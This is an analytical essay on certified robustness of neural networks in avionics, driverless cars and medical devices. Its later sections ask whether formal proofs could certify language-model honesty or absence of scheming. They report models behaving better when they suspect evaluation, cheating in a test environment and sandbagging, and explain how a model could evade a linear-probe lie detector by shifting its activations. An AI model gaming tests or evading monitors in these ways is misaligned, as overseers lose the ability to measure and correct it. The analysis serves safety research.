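Aviation authorities ask for failure rates so low that testing can't demonstrate them. For airliners, a catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers give each piece of airborne software a design assurance level, from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it could destroy the aircraft.

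Engineers combine redundant parts with strict control of how the software is written, including tracing each line of code to a requirement. Cofer (2023) explains in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, that engineers cannot trace a neural network this way because its layers and weights do not correspond to particular requirements. A proof about the network's behavior could fill part of that gap.

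Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) tried this in a joint project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance). Their network estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, and EASA notes that the estimate is for maintenance on the ground. According to Cofer, the project checked stability, robustness and monotonicity. Monotonicity means an output moves in only one direction as an input rises. For example, more signs of wear should never lengthen a bearing's estimated life.

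A stability proof resembles a robustness certificate, but it has to allow for an output that is a number instead of a class. It shows that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies |F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ δ,

so if the sensor readings move by no more than ε, the estimated life moves by no more than δ. Engineers can choose a sensible δ here, because they know how large an error a maintenance schedule can absorb.

Aviation engineers use "robustness" differently from machine-learning researchers. Cofer calls a network stable if small changes around its training examples do not change its output much, and robust if it handles inputs near the edge of its intended operating conditions. By these definitions, a robustness certificate is evidence of stability, so an engineer who has certified every test image might still lack the evidence to meet an aviation requirement for robustness.

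EASA is evidently willing to consider proofs. Collins proposed formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance", meaning evidence that EASA expects to be able to accept, and EASA later said that ForMuLA had identified formal methods as an efficient way to meet the agency's objectives. However, ForMuLA recommends no particular tools, and it calls for more research on applying formal methods to larger networks.

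Cofer is much less hopeful about cameras. In the presentation, Cofer suggests that small networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs could qualify even for level A, and that formal methods are one way to show they do nothing unintended. Cofer excludes networks that take images as input and calls perception the "hardest to verify". For level D, where a failure has only minor consequences, Cofer suggests that black-box testing might be nearly enough. Certificates are therefore most practical for networks that don't use cameras, and a low-risk camera system may not need them.

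### EASA's broader study

In May 2022, EASA launched a two-year project on approving machine-learning systems, carried out by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) describes the three applications the project studied: transcribing air traffic control speech, spotting dents and lightning damage on parked aircraft, and drone collision avoidance. Only the damage inspection uses images, and it helps maintenance inspectors rather than pilots.

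They rated formal methods as suitable for showing that a trained network is stable. But they found that, with current technology, most such proofs are local, and proofs covering all possible inputs work only for some networks with few inputs. Most tools were still academic, although a few industrial ones were appearing. They recommended combining formal, statistical and empirical methods.

This assessment has some credibility because Numalis, which sells formal verification software according to slides published by EASA, had a commercial reason to be more enthusiastic. The conclusions are the consortium's own and do not bind the regulator.

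### A runway system designed around its failures

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), Paul, Prince and other engineers at GE wrote a safety argument for a hypothetical aircraft that uses cameras to line itself up with the runway after touchdown. They assumed design assurance level A (DAL A), the strictest level, because a failure could be catastrophic. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the study in July 2026, but it is not FAA policy.

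Verification software could probably have handled their network. It reads greyscale pictures of only 8 by 16 pixels and has 128, 16, 8 and 8 neurons in its four layers. The researchers who originally built it had shrunk the pictures so that a verification tool called Marabou could analyse it. Yet Paul and colleagues' safety argument contains no robustness certificate. They rely on these measures:

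1. An input filter blocks pictures that differ too much from the training data.
2. Engineers train the network on every known "non-adversarial" variation in its input, such as noise, tilt and stretching.
3. Three cameras each feed a separate copy of the perception software.
4. The flight computer reports a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

The word "non-adversarial" excludes the attacks that most certificates address. Paul and colleagues still allow certificates, because engineers may support each step of the argument with any suitable evidence, including evidence of the network's robustness. Their paper is a template, so it shows that they could write a level A argument without a certificate, but not that a regulator would accept that argument.

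Redundant cameras could also fail together. The network's mean squared error was 15.7 on night images, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud. If all three cameras use the same network, darkness could make all three estimates wrong in the same direction, and the flight computer would detect no disagreement. A certificate wouldn't help because the network makes these errors on unaltered images. Paul and colleagues chose redundancy only as a simple illustration, and they list better ways to detect failures in flight as an open problem.

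### The first approval, still pending

Daedalean, a Swiss company, came closest to getting approval for a safety-critical perception network. Its system uses cameras to detect other aircraft, including gliders that do not broadcast their position, and warns the pilot. The company was seeking level C approval from EASA and the FAA (AIN, 2025). Its chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, said at the 2025 Paris Airshow that it was aiming for approval by the end of that year (Scerri, 2025, *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*).

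It seems to have missed that date. The US pilots' association AOPA's article *Daedalean PilotEye* reported in October 2025 that the system had passed two of four audits and that no safety-critical AI had yet won approval in civil aviation. The drone maker Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026 (Destinus, 2026). By early December 2026, neither the company nor the regulators appear to have announced an approval.

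Gouverneur's public case for the system is based on data. Daedalean trains its networks on footage from flights over different regions, verifies them on a separate dataset and then locks them. An earlier report by EASA and Daedalean covers hazard assessment, detection of unfamiliar inputs, and tracking of objects between frames. Gouverneur also stresses that the software is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. This is useful for testing but doesn't make the software robust to changes in the input.

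Universal Avionics' Aperture may be an exception to AOPA's statement. AVweb's *Universal Avionics Receives TSO Approval For Aperture* reports that the FAA authorised this video system, whose maker advertises machine learning for detecting obstacles and other aircraft. Descriptions of the initial version focus mainly on how many video feeds it can handle, and it is unclear whether the authorisation covers any neural network. Nothing public connects the product with robustness certificates.

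### A standard that is still a draft

Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing a joint standard (SAE's ARP6983, EUROCAE's ED-324) on what evidence a machine-learning component should have. In August 2025 their joint committee was working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish in June 2026, according to its presentation to the FAA, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It missed that date too, and in December 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

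The first edition would cover networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, up to level C. The committee's presentation does not mention formal methods. In Cofer's outline of an earlier draft, developers had to show generalisation, stability and robustness, and a certificate could count towards stability. Until the committee publishes the text, nobody outside it can be sure how much credit developers will get for a proof. The supporting guidance and worked examples, which might name particular methods, are not due until June 2027.

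EASA's guidance is also unfinished. EASA (2026) invited comments until August on a new edition that adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists robustness testing and performance monitoring among the evidence it expects, but not formal proofs.

### ACAS Xu uses tables, not cameras

Papers on neural network verification often use ACAS Xu, which computes how a drone should turn to avoid another aircraft, as an example of a safety-critical system. The networks in those papers take a few numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and the speeds of both aircraft. They do not process images, so a proof about them is not evidence about perception.

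The published ACAS Xu standard uses large lookup tables, not a neural network. The tables list a score for each possible manoeuvre in each situation. Researchers trained networks to imitate the tables because the networks need far less memory, and verification researchers adopted those networks as a test case. Galibert and colleagues also set out to fit a network to the tables as completely as possible.

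Verification can still be valuable for this kind of problem. Cofer describes how Collins used Marabou to analyse a separate collision-avoidance network from Boeing. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but the aircraft failed to turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. In a demonstration system, a monitor could switch from the network to a conventional backup planner. The proofs were useful because engineers could define "turn away" exactly.

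### Driverless cars

Neither Waymo nor Aurora relies on robustness certificates in its published safety argument. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, has published its general method for arguing that its cars are safe. The method combines hazard analysis, simulation, closed-course tests, cybersecurity reviews and monitoring after release. Aurora, which started hauling freight with driverless trucks in Texas in 2025, has published an outline of its safety case, including claims that the truck handles failures safely and withstands misuse.

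Crash counts provide direct evidence about injuries, which no certificate does. By January 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Its researchers reported 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than they would expect from human drivers over the same distance. But Waymo made the comparison itself, and serious crashes are rare enough to make the estimate imprecise. The figures also cover ordinary driving, when hardly anyone was attacking the cars, so they do not show how the cars would respond to an attack.

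The main international document on AI in cars is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It gives manufacturers guidance on setting safety requirements for an AI component, managing its data, testing it and monitoring it in use, but does not require certificates. In the United States, carmakers declare for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, and those standards do not require proofs about neural networks.

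### Medical imaging

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices by July 2025, about three quarters of them for radiology. The FDA's public summaries mostly report how accurately a device performed on a set of patient images. IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, is among the better tested. Its maker enrolled 900 people at ten clinics, and the device detected 87 percent of the cases it was meant to find and correctly cleared 91 percent of the people without the disease.

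Most AI medical devices reach the US market after a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the earlier product had no robustness certificate, the company can show equivalence without one, so it has little reason to introduce a new kind of evidence.

Pixel-norm certificates may suit medical images better than road scenes. A dishonest clinic that wanted to bill for unnecessary treatment could edit every pixel of a scan file, and would want the changes to be invisible to a human reviewer. The FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 names such attacks, which it calls model evasion, as a cybersecurity risk. But the clinic could instead submit another patient's scan, and no certificate would protect against that. Digital signatures that reveal whether a file has changed since it left the scanner would stop pixel edits of any size, at little cost. Neither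 signatures nor certificates would stop someone from putting the wrong patient in the scanner.

### A standard for the proofs themselves

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the general standard closest to certified robustness. It describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, including how to state the property and the range of inputs to be checked. Numalis, which makes tools for such assessments, describes itself as an editor of ISO/IEC standards on AI robustness.

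The standard is voluntary. It sets no minimum radius, so a company could follow it and report that its network is stable only under changes too small to matter. The standard would still make that result easier to compare with others, which is an improvement on every laboratory choosing its own terms.

### What the silence means

The lack of public evidence that deployed perception systems rely on certificates does not mean that none do. Companies rarely publish their full safety arguments, and a public device summary can leave out tests that the regulator saw. Military products are even harder to check. Gouverneur told Scerri that Daedalean was very active in military markets where its products do not need civil approval.

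Still, the lack of public claims is some evidence that deployed systems do not rely on certificates. A company with a mathematical guarantee for a product would probably mention it, since it would be good advertising, as Cullen and colleagues warned. The conclusion is firmer in civil aviation, because if no safety-critical perception network has approval, no approved one can depend on certificates. The uncertainty about Aperture weakens this conclusion only slightly. Thousands of vehicles and over a thousand medical devices are in use, so an unpublicised exception among them is quite possible.

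### Why companies rarely use certificates

Immature tools can explain only part of why deployed perception systems don't rely on certificates. Most verification software is academic, and Cofer describes current vision networks as huge, which makes them hard to verify. Certified networks also lose accuracy on ordinary images, and a company would have to justify that loss. But Paul and colleagues had a network small enough to verify and still based their argument on other evidence.

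Certificates also fit the hazards poorly, which seems at least as important. AOPA reports that fog, rain and dirt on the lens all degrade Daedalean's system, and the company's remedy is to add sensors such as infrared cameras. The mismatch is worse for small, distant aircraft. Suppose an aircraft covers 3 by 3 pixels and differs from the sky by 30 brightness levels in each of the three colour values. Removing it from the picture changes 27 values, an L2 distance of √27 × 30/255, or about 0.61. A network that correctly tells the two pictures apart can't have a certified radius of 0.61 or more for either one, because a radius that large would require it to give both pictures the same answer.

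The lack of a legal requirement for certificates is also a factor, but a limited one. EASA seems ready to accept formal methods, so a company could volunteer certificates if they made approval easier. Perception companies have not visibly done so, which suggests that they expect little benefit. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have protection against adversarial examples where appropriate, but it leaves the choice of protection open. In November 2025, EASA proposed aviation rules to carry out that part of the Act. If the final rules required a stated level of worst-case performance, demand for certificates could rise quickly.

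In many cases, companies probably forgo certificates because they have cheaper alternatives. A second sensor can catch an error whatever its cause, and a driverless fleet produces crash data as it operates. These measures help in ordinary conditions, whereas a certificate mostly helps under attack. They work less well against an attacker who can fool several sensors or who waits for the right moment, so a company that took deliberate attacks seriously would have more reason to pay for certificates.

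Companies did apply formal methods to the bearing-life and Boeing networks, which have few inputs and clear requirements. These networks are easier both to verify and to specify than a camera system, so the comparison can't show which advantage matters more. It is evidence, though, against the idea that aerospace companies simply dislike proofs or have never heard of them. The most likely explanation for the lack of certificates in perception is that they are difficult to produce and address a rare hazard. Better tools would make them easier to produce, but the hazard would still be rare.

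### Indirect benefits

Research on certificates has probably improved safety work even where no product relies on them. Verification software finds counterexamples as well as proofs, and the Boeing case shows how an engineer can use a counterexample to find a dangerous mistake before flight. Collins contributed its bearing-life network to the annual verification contest, which gave academic groups a realistic industrial problem. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* describes how Collins engineers are also working on formal limits to how badly a network can perform on inputs that were not in its training data.

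The research has also helped standards writers state requirements that can be tested. "The network should be reliable" is hard to test, but developers can test "a change of at most ε should move the output by at most δ" by sampling, even if they never prove it. It is hard to say how much credit certificates deserve, because research on attacks and ordinary testing also led toward such requirements. The benefit is plausible, and the Boeing case is a concrete example, but there is no public measurement of how many faults these methods have kept out of products.

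### Disclosures that would settle the question

Regulators could answer most of this without revealing trade secrets. For every approved product that contains a perception network, they could publish a short statement covering:

1. Whether the applicant submitted a formal proof about the network, and what property it covered.
2. The size and type of input change, the share of test inputs that passed, and whether the proof allowed for rounding on the product's own hardware.
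3. Whether the regulator would have granted approval without the proof.
4. Whether the product checks certificates during operation, how often a check fails and what happens next.

The third item matters most, because a company might submit a proof that did not influence the decision. Driverless operators that need no prior approval could give the same information to an independent auditor, who could publish totals without naming companies. If a regulator reported refusing a product until the maker supplied certificates, that would be the first clear case of reliance. If several years of approvals showed no such case, it would be reasonable to conclude that there is no reliance for those products, not just that none has been found publicly.

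## What the record predicts for formally checkable proxies of alignment

Some researchers also hope to prove things about language models, such as that a model is honest or that it is not scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal while pretending to cooperate. These are questions of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Nobody has produced such a proof, so the record of certified perception is one of the few guides to how the attempt might go.

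### Why honesty needs a proxy

A proof needs a statement that is exact enough to check. A lie is usually an assertion that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to mislead. To prove that a model never lies, a developer would have to define assertion, belief and intention using only the model's text and the numbers it computes, and nobody knows how. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that a proof about what an AI system "believes" requires a reliable way to extract its beliefs, which is difficult when nobody can interpret the network. People also disagree about borderline cases, such as whether a tactful omission is a lie, but a formal definition has to include or exclude each one.

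The absence of scheming is even harder to state, because it depends on what the model would do in situations that have not come up. A model waiting for a rare opportunity behaves like a cooperative one until it gets that opportunity.

A formally checkable proxy is a mathematically stated property that researchers can prove and use in place of one they cannot state exactly. Pixel-norm robustness, for example, is a proxy for seeing what a person would see. For honesty, a researcher might try to prove that a model gives the same answer however a user words the question, but a model that lies consistently would pass. The researcher could instead try to prove a property of a lie detector.

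### A certified lie detector

Some lie detectors read a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. They are attractive because a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, the hardest of these problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that the best earlier model could solve this way would take the student about six.

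The simplest such detector is a linear probe. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives its formula as

P(lie) = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability. Call w·h + b the score. A positive score means a probability above one half, and the verdict is "lie".

Suppose the score for a statement is −3, which corresponds to a 4.7 percent probability of a lie, and the probe's weight vector w has an L2 length of 2. Moving the activations by a distance r can change the score by at most 2r, so the verdict "honest" cannot change within a radius of 3/2 = 1.5. This is a Lipschitz certificate, and for a linear probe it is exact. Computing it takes one division, whatever the model's size, because the proof starts at the activations and does not cover the network that produced them.

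However, a radius of 1.5 has no fixed meaning, because it depends on how the activations are scaled. A developer could double every activation in a layer and halve the weights that read them, and the model would write the same text. The probe's weights would halve as well, so its certified radius would double to 3. Image certificates avoid this problem because a grey level means the same thing in every picture. To get a meaningful radius for the probe, researchers would have to define it by changes to the text and prove, for example, that the probe's verdict stays the same when any three or fewer words are replaced. They would then have to bound every layer below the probe, in a model many thousands of times larger than the transformers in the 2026 verification contest.

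It is also unclear who would make a small change to the activations. Users control only the text, and someone with access to the activations could switch the detector off. Rewording a question, however, might move the activations by 20. If there are 4,096 activations and the movement is unrelated to w, the score typically changes by about 2 × 20/√4,096, or 0.6, and the verdict stays the same. But the movement isn't guaranteed to be unrelated to w, and a movement of the same size along w would change the score by 40.

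The probe could entirely miss a kind of deception it was not trained on. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites evidence that models may represent different forms of deception differently, or along many directions at once. For example, a probe trained on false statements about geography might not detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. If sandbagging moves the activations at right angles to w, the probe's score stays the same however far they move. Researchers can look for more directions by training a probe, deleting its direction from the activations and training another on what remains. Certifying every probe they find this way would not show that they had found every direction.

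A certificate also does not show that the verdict is right. A lie with a score of −3 gets the same certificate as a true statement with that score. In perception, engineers can measure how often certified predictions are wrong because a person can look at the picture. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. A model that states a falsehood may be lying, mistaken or playing a part the user requested. If up to 80 labels in 1,000 might be wrong, a measured accuracy of 95 percent could mean a true accuracy anywhere from 87 to 100 percent.

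Rounding is less of a problem here than it was for image classifiers. If rounding in the lower layers shifts the activations by less than 1.5, the certificate covers the shift. The exception is a rounding error that changes the model's next word, because the rest of the reply may then be different.

Even a correct and stable verdict has to lead to something useful. Suppose one reply in 10,000 contains a serious lie, and a detector catches 95 percent of these lies but also flags 1 percent of honest replies. In a million replies, it flags 95 lies and about 10,000 honest replies. Someone has to sort through all of them, and a certificate does not reduce their number. *Telling FIBS* cites a study in which an AI agent that audits other models did not measurably improve when researchers gave it tools that read a model's internals.

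Developers would probably use the detector. *Telling FIBS* reports that probes do at least as well as text-only monitors on several tasks, including detecting models that answer unsafe requests with deliberately false information, and that some production systems already use probes. Developers would be less likely to adopt a certificate for the probe, because they can use a good probe without one.

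The proof would therefore show that the verdict is stable under small numerical changes, which few people had reason to worry about, but it would leave open almost everything people want to know.

### The argument from precedent

The case for expecting more results like this one goes as follows:

1. Nobody can state exactly what people want, whether that is a model that sees what a person would see or one that is honest.
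2. Researchers who want a proof anyway choose a proxy largely because they can prove it.
3. In perception, proofs about such a proxy came first for small ranges, cost accuracy, mostly failed to carry over to natural changes, and found few users.
4. This happened because of how researchers chose the proxy, and images had little to do with it.
5. Proofs about proxies for alignment will therefore probably go the same way.

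The second premise has exceptions. Certificates against adversarial stickers started from an attack that someone could carry out, and they are among the best results in the field. A proxy for alignment might likewise work better if it started from a known way that models deceive people rather than from a convenient norm.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Small ranges probably are a general problem, because the slack in a proof accumulates through the layers of any deep network. But the poor results in fog seem to come from smoothed networks' reliance on broad patterns of light and dark, which is specific to images. Low adoption also has causes that may not apply to language models. A carmaker can add a second sensor and has little reason to fear attacks on its sign reader. A developer who suspects a model of deceiving people has no obvious equivalent of a second sensor, and would have a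 much stronger motive to pay for a relevant proof if one existed.

### Predictions that could fail

The argument is useful only if it rules out some results, so the table gives one prediction for each part of the pattern and a result that would count against it. The date and the thresholds are judgement calls.

| Pattern in perception | Prediction up to the end of 2030 | Result that would refute it |
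|---|---|---|
| Small ranges | Proofs about full-size language models cover only numerical changes to activations or replacements of a few words | A lie detector with a proven verdict on half of its test statements, for a set of rewordings that includes 90 percent of those people write |
| Lost capability | Training a model so that such proofs can start from its text costs at least 5 points on ordinary benchmarks | A loss of less than 1 point |
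| Little transfer | A certified detector catches no more lies of an unfamiliar kind than an uncertified one that is equally good on familiar lies | An advantage of 5 points or more in several independent tests |
| Few users | No leading developer publishes a safety argument that would have a gap without such a certificate | One such safety argument |

The prediction about capability applies only to proofs that start from the text. The probe certificate described above does not reduce capability, because getting it doesn't require retraining the model. It is also nearly useless, which suggests that a loss of capability is a sign that a proof constrains the network in some way.

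The prediction about transfer is the easiest to test. If the uncertified detector catches 70 percent of unfamiliar lies and the certified one 75 percent, researchers would need to test each detector on about 1,250 lies to have an 80 percent chance of noticing the difference. They could use models that other researchers had trained to deceive in a specific way, which would make the labels less doubtful. The prediction about users is the least informative. Four years is a short time for any new method to appear in a safety argument, so the prediction could come true even if the rest of the argument is wrong.

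### Checking outputs instead of the network

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach called Guaranteed Safe AI that could make the precedent irrelevant. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model, or at least proves an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

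Checking an output doesn't require understanding the network that produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. An umpire can likewise check that a move is legal without knowing why the player chose it.

One example is a language model that translates a program from C to Rust. The specification requires the Rust program to do the same thing as the C program and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. The world model lists the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. If the language model hides a back door in the translation, the two programs behave differently, so no valid proof of equivalence exists. The proof doesn't depend on whether the model was lying, so no proxy for honesty is needed.

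The idea behind Guaranteed Safe AI resembles an earlier proposal by Sanjit Seshia, one of its co-authors, to specify what a whole vehicle must do without specifying its perception network. Perception research therefore offers some support for Guaranteed Safe AI, since a requirement such as "stay on the taxiway" led to more useful analyses than a pixel norm did, though those analyses were only as good as the error measurements they used.

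A world model has the same weakness, which Dalrymple and colleagues quantify. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, that lower bound is 37 percent if the error rate is one in a thousand and 99.9 percent if it is one in a million. A model of a program running on a known computer might come close to the lower error rate, but a model that has to predict how people react would not.

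In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) makes this objection in general form, arguing that an accurate world model is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty and allow for every way a person might plausibly act instead of predicting one. They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. These are good replies, although requiring a proof to cover every plausible human reaction may rule out most useful plans.

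They also argue that an AI system can be very dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that an accurate world model is possible. This is less convincing, because the accurate model might exist only inside the dangerous system, in a form that nobody can read or trust. A plan can also succeed without an accurate forecast if whoever carries it out keeps adjusting to what happens.

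The specification problem arises again for outputs such as advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on the person receiving it, among other things. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring a chatbot never to give advice that it believes to be harmful, but verifying this means extracting the model's beliefs, which was the purpose of the lie detector. They also describe specifications that use a neural network to represent a human concept, but Mangal and colleagues' objection to relying on a second network in perception applies to these too. The precedent therefore doesn't apply to Guaranteed Safe AI for outputs with exact requirements, such as code, but it does for open-ended conversation.

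### Cheap proofs and exact specifications

AI systems have also become very good at writing proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, was ready a day after the models found the proof.

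Dalrymple and colleagues hoped for something close to this in 2024. They wrote that proving even simple properties of software took a lot of specialised labour, and suggested training AI systems to do most of it. Nobody has to trust the system that writes a proof, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it. If that code is correct, it will reject any supposed proof of a false theorem, even one from a scheming model.

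A perfect prover could, however, prove a true theorem that isn't the one people needed. Mathematicians had an exact statement of the local smoothing conjecture, and agreed on what it meant, for 35 years before anyone proved it, but honesty has no such statement. With a perfect prover in 2017, researchers could have certified the true robustness radius of every image classifier, but the radii would still have been in pixel norms and a classifier could have been wrong.

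AI systems may be able to help with specifications too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest asking them to propose definitions, criticise them, and find cases where two definitions give different results. Given two definitions of lying, a model might find a conversation that contains a lie under only one of them, and people could decide which definition they prefer. This should improve definitions considerably, but the process is still slow and depends on human judgement. People would also need some assurance that the model is not steering them towards a definition it can get around.

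Formal methods have done much better where good specifications already exist. For a sorting program, a complete requirement is that the output contains the same items as the input, in sorted order. Dalrymple and colleagues describe writing specifications as routine in the automated design of control systems and often achievable for ordinary software. Even there, a proof covers only what it models, and they note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

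For AI systems, the closest equivalent is a boundary around what a model can do. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what would most improve AI security. Formal verification of specific security properties, such as preventing an AI system from sending out data without permission, ranked ninth in importance. The paper discloses that the company of one author, Everett Smith, sells tools for overseeing AI agents and could benefit from this recommendation. Still, the ranking suggests demand for proofs about exact boundaries, and developers may well adopt them long before anyone certifies a model as honest.

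### Why alignment may be harder than perception

The lack of agreed labels makes accuracy uncertain and can also hide failures. Researchers could count the mistakes certified classifiers made in fog, so they discovered that the classifiers do poorly there. If a certified lie detector did poorly on a new kind of lie, its users might never find out.

Language models also differ from road signs in that they can often detect when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Models may also not disclose such suspicions. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes earlier AISI tests in which Claude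 Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behavior, and there is some evidence that it might. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent after peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The work covered one environment and took a few days, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

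Anthropic's own audit is broader but harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model read the results of interpretability tools and connected test awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of audit transcripts. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

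A model that behaves differently in tests than in use undermines certificates computed on a test set. Mangal and colleagues' guarantee for image classifiers assumes that test images and deployment images come from the same source. Such a model's behaviour in tests and its behaviour in use come from different sources by definition, and the model itself creates the difference. If it cheated 7 percent of the time in an obvious test and 34 percent of the time in use, the test would understate its cheating rate by a factor of nearly five. A certificate around the activations recorded in the test would cover the model's behaviour in use only if the activations in use were less than the certified radius away from them.

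A model can also learn to exploit the proxy during training. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever the lie detector flags a statement. For a lie with a score of +3, the model can avoid the penalty by telling the truth, or it can keep lying and shift its activations by slightly more than 1.5 in the direction opposite to w. Training rewards both solutions equally, and the shift may be easier to learn. The old certificates would remain valid only for the model as it was before this training.

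Großmann summarises two kinds of experiment. In some, stronger optimisation of a stand-in for human judgement first improved the results and then made them worse. In others, training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning encouraged it to hide its intentions. Certified training of image classifiers has a milder version of this problem, because it favours networks that are easy to prove things about but does not reward them for hiding information.

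Developers could avoid much of this by never using the detector in training. But if they discarded every model that failed the check and trained another, they would still be selecting to some degree for models that pass it dishonestly. If every new model is dishonest and each has a 1 in 20 chance of passing, the chance that at least one has passed exceeds 50 percent after 14 attempts. As a partial remedy, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using only specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that optimizing further gains nothing.

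### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Several recent papers prove that verifying alignment is impossible in some sense. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI system and must approve only those that never perform some forbidden action, such as opening a safe. The paper proves that no set of rules backed by machine-checkable evidence can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

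The proof uses programs that search for something and open the safe only if they find it. For example, one program looks for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes. It never opens the safe exactly if no such number exists, which is what Goldbach's conjecture states. Someone could write a similar program for any search, so a complete set of rules would have to correctly identify every search that never ends. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no procedure can do this.

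*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that any algorithm for certifying highly capable AI systems must sometimes certify an unsafe system, fail to certify a safe one, or take impractically long. It also proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will still hold after a system next rewrites itself. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about computing time, assuming that systems are very flexible and must be safe on every possible input.

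These theorems rule out both a universal verifier and a certificate that stays valid however a system changes itself. Anyone who promises either should have to explain which of the theorems' assumptions fails.

Worst-case results do not rule out verifying a particular system. Großmann, who is sceptical of alignment guarantees, says that they do not make every restricted system hard to verify. The history of perception supports this. Großmann notes that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Yet the best software solves most of the tasks in the annual contest. Those tasks are small, and theory helps to explain why they have to be. But problems with accuracy and relevance limited the use of certificates at least as much as worst-case complexity did.

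A verifier can also give up completeness, as bound propagation does. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper could refuse every program without a proof, and the AI system could then rewrite the program in a form that is easier to check. A time limit on programs would make every rule checkable, though at worst the check takes about as long as running the program for the whole limit. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstruction is not typical and comes from programs designed to cause it. A scheming model might design such programs, but refusing them loses only some useful work.

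Gumbau Mezquita's result about self-modification similarly allows a developer to verify one fixed system at a single point in time. A developer could freeze each version of a model, much as Daedalean locks its networks after training, and verify it again after every update. This would exclude models that keep learning while in use, and it would be practical only if each verification did not require too many resources.

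All these theorems start from an exactly stated property, such as whether a safe is open or closed. A proof of honesty gets stuck before that point, because developers don't know exactly what property to verify. They would still have that problem even if all the theorems were false.

### How much weight one precedent bears

Certified perception is a single case, and its disappointing results are not independent. Small radii and lost accuracy are part of why companies don't use certificates, so low adoption should not count as separate evidence.

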